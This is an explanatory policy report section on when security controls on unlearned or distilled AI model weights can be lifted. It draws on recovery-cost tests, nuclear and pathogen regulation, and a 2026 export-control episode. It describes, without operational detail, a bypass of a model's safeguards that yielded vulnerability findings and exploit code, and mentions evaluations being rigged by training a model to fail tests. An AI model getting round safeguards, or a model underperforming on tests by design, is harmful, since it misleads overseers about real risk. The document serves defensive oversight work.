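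A test result applies only to the tools and data available at the time of the test. An attacker can connect the unchanged weights to a better search engine, a specialist program or a newer model.

Meta has already reassessed a model for this reason. Muse Spark Contemplating builds on Muse Spark by coordinating several AI agents to answer a question. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* concludes that this addition did not move the model across a risk threshold. The developer of a closed model can repeat this check whenever it adds a tool, but once weights are published, other people add the tools, and the developer can't withdraw the model if a later check gives a worrying result.

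Search makes it especially hard to show that a capability is gone, because a model may be able to look up what it no longer knows. Experts in a field tend to search it more effectively than beginners, so a model without the knowledge might also search badly. Casper and colleagues consider this plausible but know of no direct test of it in large models. Until someone runs one, testers should give the modified model a browser and suitable documents as part of the attack.

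A fall in the cost of recovering a capability does not always make publication riskier. If the price of computing falls by two-thirds, an $80,000 attack whose only expense is computing will cost about $27,000, but attacks on rival open models will also become cheaper. A new collection of specialist data is more likely to change how the model compares with its rivals, because the data may help a model that lacks the facts much more than one that already has them.

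### What final weights cannot prove

Unlearning research began partly as a response to privacy laws that let people ask a company to delete their data. A company that has trained a model on the data may then have to show that the model no longer depends on it. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2022) argues that nobody can show this from the final weights.

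Their reason is that different training data can produce the same weights. Take a model that consists of one number, *w*, and learns by reducing its average squared distance from the examples in each batch. The update depends on

2 × (*w* − *m*),

where *m* is the average of the batch. A batch containing 2 and 6 has the same average as one containing 3 and 5, so both change *w* by exactly the same amount. If someone asks the developer to forget the 6, it can truthfully say that training on 3 and 5 would have led to the present model. It could then claim to have unlearned the 6 without changing anything.

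Even a complete record of the weights at every step would not show which batch was used, because either batch could have produced each recorded update. A substitute batch that produces exactly the same update is harder to find for a model with billions of weights. But an auditor who repeats a training run has to tolerate small discrepancies, because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different hardware. The substitute batch therefore only has to produce an update within that tolerance.

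Thudi and colleagues concluded that unlearning is well defined only as a procedure. A company can make an auditable claim that it ran a particular algorithm designed for outside scrutiny, but it cannot prove unlearning by presenting a set of weights. Deeb and Roger define removal to mean that the weights would be the same whichever version of a fact the model had learned. An auditor with only one set of weights cannot test this either, because the test requires comparing the results of training on different data.

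The argument matters less for dangerous capabilities, because the public mainly needs to know what an attacker could do with the weights, rather than whether a particular document influenced the model. Testers can measure what an attacker could do, to some extent, without knowing the weights' history. The argument does mean that a developer cannot publish weights, claim to have applied unlearning, and expect others to confirm this by inspecting them.

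An audit of the training process adds evidence that an attack cannot supply. The auditor can check whether the developer used the declared algorithm and forget set, and can look for any stage where the developer trained the model on the test questions or taught it to fail them. The auditor can also rerun parts of the training from saved records. Casper and colleagues list such "proof of training" methods among the ways to establish where a model came from.

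The audit also checks whether the developer followed the same procedure on its final model as in its small experiments. Otherwise, even thorough tests of unlearn-and-distil on models with 1 billion parameters don't support a claim about the large model. Auditors should see the records as training proceeds, because a developer that assembles them afterwards can choose what to include.

A developer may have run RMU exactly as recorded, on the documents it listed, and still left most of the knowledge in the weights. An audit can reduce the suspicion that someone rigged the test, but only attacks on the weights can show how much protection the procedure achieved.

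### A decision based on recovery costs

Suppose a developer wants to publish a model that once had a dangerous biological capability. Testers choose a target level of that capability and look for the cheapest way to reach it from three starting points. Reaching it costs $2,000 from the unlearned model, $80,000 from a distilled version of the unlearned model, and $50,000 from the best open-weight model.

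The following rule for using these figures is a synthesis, and does not come from any law, company framework or study. Let *R* be the cheapest way to restore the capability in the modified weights and *O* the cheapest way to reach the same level from a public model. After publication, an attacker would pay

min(*R*, *O*).

The modified weights pass for this capability if *R* is at least as large as *O*, because publishing them would not make the target level cheaper to reach.

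| Model to be published | *R* | Attacker's lowest cost before release | Attacker's lowest cost after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearned | $2,000 | $50,000 | $2,000 |
| Unlearned, then distilled | $80,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |

The unlearned model clearly fails, since publishing it would make the capability 25 times cheaper. The distilled model passes narrowly. *R* and *O* are the costs of the cheapest attacks testers have found, and someone may find cheaper ones. If a missed attack could restore the distilled model for half the price, *R* would be $40,000 and the model would fail. A cautious developer would require a margin, perhaps that *R* be three times *O*, and would try as hard to lower *R* as it did to lower *O*.

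Testers should also report the components of each cost as well as the total, because a component can become cheaper after the weights are released. Suppose restoring the distilled model's capability takes $65,000 of data and $15,000 of computing, while adapting the open model takes $10,000 of data and $40,000 of computing. The distilled model is then more expensive, at $80,000 against $50,000. If someone later publishes the data, the distilled model will cost only $15,000 to restore, while the open model will cost $40,000 to adapt. The developer cannot recall the distilled model's weights when this happens.

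Testing at a single target level can miss another difference between the models. The open model might reach that level for $50,000 and improve no further, whereas an attacker who spent $120,000 on the distilled model might make it considerably more dangerous. Testing at two or three levels would reveal this. The rule also does not imply that the capability is harmless at its present price of $50,000.

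If the unlearned weights moved to a lower security tier, an attacker would also have to pay to steal them. If the theft cost $60,000, the total would be $62,000, which is more than it costs to adapt the open model. But almost all of that deterrent would come from the remaining security rather than the unlearning. If the thief then posted the weights online, anyone else could restore the capability for $2,000.

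These figures cover only one biological capability. The distilled model may be better than any public model at finding software flaws, an ability that nobody in this example has tried to remove or measure. Its developer would have to repeat the process for cybersecurity and every other capability that was a reason for the security controls.

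## Who lifts controls, on what evidence, and whether they can return

Recovery costs can inform a decision to lift security controls, but someone still has to make that decision and notice if it was wrong. Developers' frameworks and AI laws give little guidance on either. Regulators of nuclear material and dangerous pathogens have more experience, because they have written rules for ending controls once the material is diluted or the pathogen weakened.

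### Nuclear material that nobody can practicably recover

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) accounts for nuclear material and inspects it to check that states do not divert it to weapons. *Algorithm for Establishing Safeguards Termination Concentration Limits*, by Hogue, Moran and colleagues, quotes the rule for ending these safeguards from paragraph 11 of INFCIRC/153, the model for agreements under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Safeguards end once the IAEA determines that the material has been consumed, has been diluted until it is useless for any relevant nuclear activity, or has become "practicably irrecoverable".

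A company holding nuclear material cannot itself decide to end IAEA safeguards on it. In the United States, under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Termination from IAEA safeguards* (2018), the government asks the IAEA to end them. If the IAEA agrees, the Commission notifies the affected companies.

The term "practicably irrecoverable" took years to define. Consultants who met at the IAEA in 1989 could not agree on several points, including inert dilution, which means mixing recoverable waste with harmless material until the concentration of nuclear material is low enough for safeguards to end. Mixing a tonne of waste containing 100 grams of plutonium with nine tonnes of sand lowers the concentration from 100 grams per tonne to 10, but all the plutonium is still there. *Unresolved-issues concerning the final disposal of nuclear material discards* suggested testing highly radioactive liquid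 waste by its ratio of fission products (the fragments of split atoms) to nuclear material, which doesn't change when inert material is added.

Regulators of unlearned models would likewise need a measure that superficial treatment can't improve.

In mid-1994, the IAEA adopted a policy for ending safeguards on nuclear waste. According to *Termination of international safeguards on nuclear material discards*, the policy focuses on reprocessing waste that operators have already conditioned, for example by setting it in glass. The type of waste, its conditioning and its concentration must all meet specific criteria, and operators need approval for how they handle the waste until safeguards end. The IAEA also asks the storing state to give notice if it later moves or processes the waste.

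Without such notice, the IAEA could lose track of the material. Hogue and colleagues explain that a state with only the basic agreement makes no further reports on the waste, and inspectors no longer verify it. States that have accepted the more demanding Additional Protocol must report the location and any further processing of intermediate- and high-level waste containing plutonium, highly enriched uranium or uranium-233.

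In 2016 another group of consultants recommended that recovering plutonium or enriched uranium from waste should take ten times as much effort as producing similar material from ore. This resembles the earlier comparison between *R*, the cost of restoring a capability in modified weights, and *O*, the cost of reaching the same level from a public model. The consultants were in effect asking for *R* to be at least ten times *O*, rather than the three times suggested earlier.

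Hogue and colleagues turned the idea of effort into a formula for the highest concentration at which safeguards may end:

*T* = *c* × *W* × Σ(*k* × *E* × *H* × *V*).

The sum covers five steps, from opening the container to converting the recovered material into an oxide. For each step, *E* is the effort required, on a scale where processing ore is 100, and *k* is the step's share of the total work. *H* adjusts for radiation hazards and *V* for the volume to be processed. *W* reflects how much of the material a weapon requires, and *c* is a constant that sets the limit for uranium ore at 1,000 grams per tonne.

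Sealing natural uranium in cement doubles the effort of the opening step but leaves the other four unchanged. Opening is only 5 per cent of the work, so total effort rises from 100 to 105 and the limit from 1,000 to 1,050 grams per tonne. For plutonium in highly radioactive ceramic waste, the limit is 22 grams per tonne. At that concentration, a state would have to process about 360 tonnes to obtain 8 kilograms, the amount used in the formula as significant for a weapon.

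Specialists at four institutions provided the effort scores, which Hogue and colleagues admit are somewhat subjective. The formula also doesn't yet include the tenfold margin. But it lets a critic challenge the judgement by disputing a particular score instead of arguing about the word "practicably".

### Attractiveness level E

The US Department of Energy uses similar reasoning for nuclear material at its sites. It grades material by how attractive it would be to someone building a weapon, from level A for assembled weapons to level E for material that would need difficult and complex processing. Radioactivity can lower the grade because it makes material harder to handle.

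Energy Facility Contractors Group's *Termination of Safeguards Controls Best Business Practices* (2014) explains how sites have ended safeguards in practice. Material normally had to reach level E, and the permitted concentration depended on how hard it would be to extract:

| Form of the material | Highest concentration by weight |
|---|---|
| Solutions, impure oxides, sweepings | 0.1% |
| Filters, oils, contaminated plastics | 0.2% |
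| Material embedded in glass, high-fired ash | 0.5% |
| Vitrified, cemented or polymer-encapsulated material | 1.0% |

Sites could dilute material to 0.1 per cent with the department's approval, although the IAEA's consultants had disagreed about this kind of practice. The department had less reason to worry than the IAEA, because a waste organisation still had to account to it for the diluted material, whereas the IAEA might receive no further reports.

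The site also had to measure the material, get a decision that the department had no use for it, and store it apart from anything still under safeguards. Otherwise a thief could remove valuable material by passing it off as waste. Local federal managers could approve termination for level E material, but more attractive material needed approval from higher management. If material had to return to control after termination, the site put it back on its inventory.

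The guide required a site to assume that residue left in pipes and equipment was as attractive as the most attractive material ever put through the process, unless the site could show otherwise. A similar rule would suit modified weights well. A derivative model could keep its parent's classification until tests justified a lower one.

The U.S. Department of Energy has replaced the orders behind the guide twice. Its *Nuclear Material Control and Accountability* (2023) kept the 0.1 per cent figure as one route to final disposal. It allowed a site to end safeguards on a whole facility only if the remaining nuclear material was waste or residue at level E. The department's *Safeguards and Security Program* (2026), approved on 5 August, keeps level E in its grading table but relies more on security plans written for each site. Federal officials must approve those plans and may not delegate the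 acceptance of security risks.

### Weakened pathogens

The Federal Select Agent Program regulates American laboratories that hold especially dangerous pathogens and toxins. Weakening, or attenuating, a pathogen does not by itself free the strain from regulation, according to the programme's *FAQ*. To exclude a strain, the health secretary must determine that it "does not pose a severe threat to public health and safety", under the rule in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations. A laboratory applies in writing with scientific evidence and receives a written decision. The programme publishes the strains it excludes.

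Under the Federal Select Agent Program's *Exclusion Guidance Document*, an applicant has to identify the mutations that weaken the strain, document that the strain has not caused disease, and measure its loss of virulence in a suitable animal or plant. The applicant also has to provide data on how often the mutations revert and how difficult it would be to restore full virulence by engineering.

Developers of modified models need the same two kinds of evidence. A capability can return by accident when a user compresses the model or fine-tunes it for an innocent purpose, and an attacker can restore it deliberately. Developers need evidence on both because a model might resist one and not the other.

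One successful application for exclusion shows how large a safety margin can be. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Select Agents and Toxins Exclusions* describes a strain of the bacterium that causes botulism, excluded from controls in December 2019, in which scientists had disabled the toxin with three changes. Tests indicated that the changes were stable. The altered toxin had no effect on mice at more than 22,000 times the dose of active toxin that would kill half of them. An unlearned model that narrowly passes a test after a $1,000 attack has a far smaller margin.

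The programme can consult experts from the departments of health, agriculture, homeland security and defence, and an unsuccessful applicant can ask for reconsideration. If someone manipulates an excluded strain in a way that restores or enhances its virulence, the resulting strain comes under the regulations again.

Removing an entire pathogen from the list is less straightforward. Wells, Grisham and Parker (2025), in *Trimming tiers*, found no public criteria for doing so and called the system a "regulatory one-way street". The government has changed the most restricted tier's membership only twice since creating it, both times by adding a pathogen. Wells and colleagues argue that the extra costs discourage research that could make these pathogens less dangerous, although they welcome the clearer criteria in the latest review. They prefer the approach to endangered species, which the government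 lists and delists using the same criteria.

Using the same criteria to impose and lift controls would also help AI developers, although a modified model would still need closer testing than a new one because it may still contain hidden knowledge.

### Where the comparisons fail

After a developer uses unlearning to remove a capability, the parent model still exists unless the developer deletes it, and examining the derivative model does not show who has access to the parent. By contrast, a regulator can clear a batch of nuclear waste by examining the batch, because plutonium sealed in cement is no longer available in a purer form.

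Copying also makes recovery much cheaper per user. Someone who extracts 8 kilograms of plutonium from 360 tonnes of waste has to process another 360 tonnes to get the next 8. An attacker who restores a model's capability pays once and can then share copies. If the restoration costs $80,000 and 1,000 people use the result, it costs $80 per person. The margin between *R* and *O* still shows whether a release makes the capability cheaper. But because attackers can share the cost, a high *R* deters a group of them much less than an equally high extraction cost would deter a group seeking plutonium.

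Pathogens are a closer comparison because they reproduce, but growing and moving them takes equipment and skill, and a culture can die or mutate. Model weights can be sent across the world in minutes without changing.

Nuclear inspectors can also measure a concentration and state the error, which testers of a model cannot do for a recovery cost.

The pathogen rule's return of controls is even harder to reproduce for AI weights, because the rule works best against registered laboratories, which the government can inspect. Officials would rarely learn that someone had retrained published weights on a private machine. A law could still bring restored models back under control, giving officials grounds to act against a company that hosted or sold one.

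These differences matter less when weights only move to a lower security tier, because the developer still knows where the authorised copies are and can require notice before anyone fine-tunes them. The IAEA similarly asks for notice before a state processes old waste.

### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government imposed controls on two leading AI models and lifted them 18 days later. The episode shows that officials can reverse a restriction quickly, but it offers little guidance on releasing weights.

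Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Like the later 5.1 versions, they are one model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

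The Commerce Department's licence requirement of 12 June covered every foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the department's two legal grounds. The first was its power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was its power to require licences where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence services in countries of concern, including China and Russia. The government's case therefore depended on who might obtain the capability as well as on what the model could do.

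Mayer Brown accepted that public reports of the models' offensive abilities gave this concern some factual basis. But it found no precedent for requiring licences for every foreign person worldwide on these grounds. It also questioned whether using a model through a remote service counts as an export, since three of the department's own advisory opinions suggested that it does not. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* cites anonymous sources for a possible worry that a China-linked group could reach Mythos through the bypass.

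On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Fable 5 remained restricted until 30 June, when the department lifted the controls on both models. According to The Next Web, Anthropic promised three things in exchange: to find and fix security risks, to tell the government about malicious use, and to contribute to standards for later models.

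Anthropic had argued that the bypass gave users little they could not get elsewhere. In its tests, less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even the small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a separate AI system that checks requests and answers, and reported that it blocked the technique in over 99 per cent of cases. But the classifier also raised more false alarms during ordinary programming. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extremely strong.

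None of this would justify publishing the weights. The classifier runs on Anthropic's servers, so someone with a copy of the weights could run the model without it. The comparison with weaker models covered only what one bypass had revealed. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and a thief would get that full ability.

The episode is also a poor guide to the evidence another developer would need. Lifting the controls on a closed model was reversible, because the weights stayed on protected servers and Anthropic could suspend access again. Officials could reasonably accept less evidence for that than for publicly releasing a modified model's weights.

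Anthropic and several partners have begun drafting a scale to rate how severe such bypasses are. It would score how far a bypass takes users beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how much effort an attack needs and how easily others could discover the method. Testers could use the first three criteria to score attacks that restore an unlearned capability. Discoverability should count for less before an open release, because the developer can't repair downloaded copies once someone publishes the method.

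### Copies left behind by a cleared derivative

Each clearance should cover one exact file. A developer can identify the file by its cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the contents that changes if anyone alters them. Without this check, an employee could accidentally publish the parent model under the derivative's name, or a thief could use that name to smuggle the parent out. The nuclear rule against storing terminated and controlled material together guards against a similar substitution.

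The parent needs the same protection as before, and so do many of the files that a developer creates while modifying it. Training software saves checkpoints, which are intermediate copies of the weights, and a checkpoint from early in unlearning may have almost all of the original capability. A derivative distributed as the parent plus a separate correction cannot leave security controls, because users can remove the correction and recover the parent exactly.

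Distillation also leaves behind the teacher's outputs. If the developer collected them before unlearning, they may contain the dangerous knowledge, and someone could use them to train another model. Outputs collected after unlearning are less worrying, but the developer would have to test them before treating them as harmless.

The tests also produce dangerous files. A team that succeeds in restoring a capability has a restored model, the data that worked and a record of the best settings. If these files leaked, they could save an attacker most of the work that the test was supposed to measure. The developer therefore has to protect or delete the test materials even after publishing the derivative.

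Backups are easy to overlook because automated systems create them. Cloud providers, outside testers and former partners may also hold copies. Before clearing a derivative, the developer should list everywhere the parent and its checkpoints have been and confirm who is responsible for each remaining copy.

### Deletion and preservation

Securely deleting the parent model's weights would remove the need to guard them, and under Commitment 6 of the EU's code of practice, secure deletion ends the duty to protect them. A developer that has always stored the weights in encrypted form can make the copies unreadable by destroying the keys, but any decrypted copy that someone made earlier would still be readable. An auditor can confirm that the developer followed its deletion procedure, but can't prove that no other copy exists.

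In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models it uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included research on past models and the possibility that models have morally relevant interests. Anthropic therefore cannot end the need for security controls on those models by deleting their weights unless it breaks its commitment.

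Preserving a model doesn't require keeping it in use, so preservation conflicts with security less than it seems to. A developer could delete the working copies, checkpoints and routine backups, and keep two encrypted copies offline in separate vaults, with the keys divided among several people. This would leave a thief far fewer ways to reach the weights. The developer would still have to maintain the vaults for decades and arrange for someone to take them over if the company failed.

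The parent can also be useful after its derivative has left security controls, because if users report that a removed capability has returned, investigators can compare the two models to find out what went wrong. A developer without a preservation commitment might therefore keep the parent for a fixed period after release and then delete it. The developer would have to keep the parent at its original level of security during that period.

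### Who makes the determination

The earlier regimes and the Fable 5 case differ in who decides and in what happens if the danger returns:

| Decision | Who decides | Main evidence | If the danger returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending IAEA safeguards | The IAEA | Type of waste, conditioning, concentration | Notice of later processing may alert the IAEA |
| Ending Energy Department safeguards | Federal officials | Measured material, usually at level E | The site puts the material back on its inventory |
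| Excluding a weakened pathogen | The Federal Select Agent Program | Stability, tests of virulence, difficulty of restoring it | The restored strain comes under regulation |
| Lifting the controls on Fable 5 | The Commerce Department | New classifier, CAISI's tests and comparisons with weaker models, as Anthropic reported them | Officials could seek new restrictions while the weights stay closed |

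Self-certification, in which the developer itself decides whether to lift controls, is fastest. The developer knows how it trained the model and can run tests without sending the weights elsewhere. But it has a commercial interest in a favourable result, and it chooses which attacks to try and when to stop testing.

Outside reviewers have less reason than the developer to stop testing early, if the developer does not control their access, funding or right to publish. They may still lack authority, as OpenAI's reviewers did over the release of gpt-oss. A stronger arrangement would let reviewers run their own attacks on the weights and prevent the developer from lifting controls until it had publicly answered their objections.

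A government can use secret intelligence about likely thieves and can reimpose controls by law. But it may be slow, lack technical staff or respond to political pressure. The Next Web notes that several outlets attributed the reversal on Fable 5 partly to industry criticism and fear of falling behind foreign rivals, though officials did not give that explanation. Written decisions and a right to reconsideration, as in the pathogen programme, would make such influence easier to detect and challenge.

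The Energy Department can approve a site's criteria in advance and let the site apply them to routine waste. An AI regulator could handle large numbers of derivatives in a similar way. It could approve a developer's tests for minor versions of a model that had already left security controls, and review more consequential cases individually.

The requirements for lifting controls could reasonably depend on how easily the decision could be reversed, though this is a synthesis and not an existing rule. A developer could move weights down one security tier on its own authority if it reported the change and its reasons. Giving copies to outside organisations would require independent testing. Open release would require a government determination whenever the parent model had crossed a capability threshold.

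### Staged access before publication

Before publishing a derivative's weights, a developer might offer the model through its own servers, which would show whether ordinary users can still obtain the capability. This would reveal little about whether retraining could restore the capability, because users could not change the weights.

Outside testers could then try fine-tuning, compression, merging and other attacks on the model inside a secure facility, without taking a copy away. This stage is the most informative because people other than the defence's inventors choose the attacks. The developer could offer a reward for restoring the capability. Anthropic did something similar for closed models when it opened a programme for researchers to submit possible bypasses of Fable 5.

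The next stage might be to give copies to selected universities or companies, but this is closer to open release than it seems. If each recipient has a probability *q* of leaking the weights in a year, the chance of at least one leak among *n* independent recipients is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If 20 recipients each have an independent 2 per cent chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak is about 33 per cent. Sharing the weights this widely should therefore require evidence nearly as strong as publishing them would. Having researchers work with the weights inside a secure facility would avoid most of this risk.

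Developers already stage the release of closed models. Mythos 5 returned gradually, and Mayer Brown describes another developer that gave new models first to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. Anthropic has also promised designated government partners access to models and safeguards before broad release. That promise covers models that materially advance the state of the art in areas relevant to national security, so it might not apply to an unlearned version of an older model, even if Anthropic planned to publish its weights.

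Each stage should have a minimum length, a required amount of testing and a result that would send the model back to stricter controls. If testers restore the capability for $10,000 when the developer had estimated $80,000, the developer should withdraw access and investigate the removal method, including its use on other models. Patching that attack alone and resuming the schedule would not be enough, because the mistaken estimate suggests that the original tests missed other attacks too.

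Once the weights are public, the developer can only warn users, withdraw its own hosted version, ask hosting sites to remove restored copies and keep later versions under security controls.
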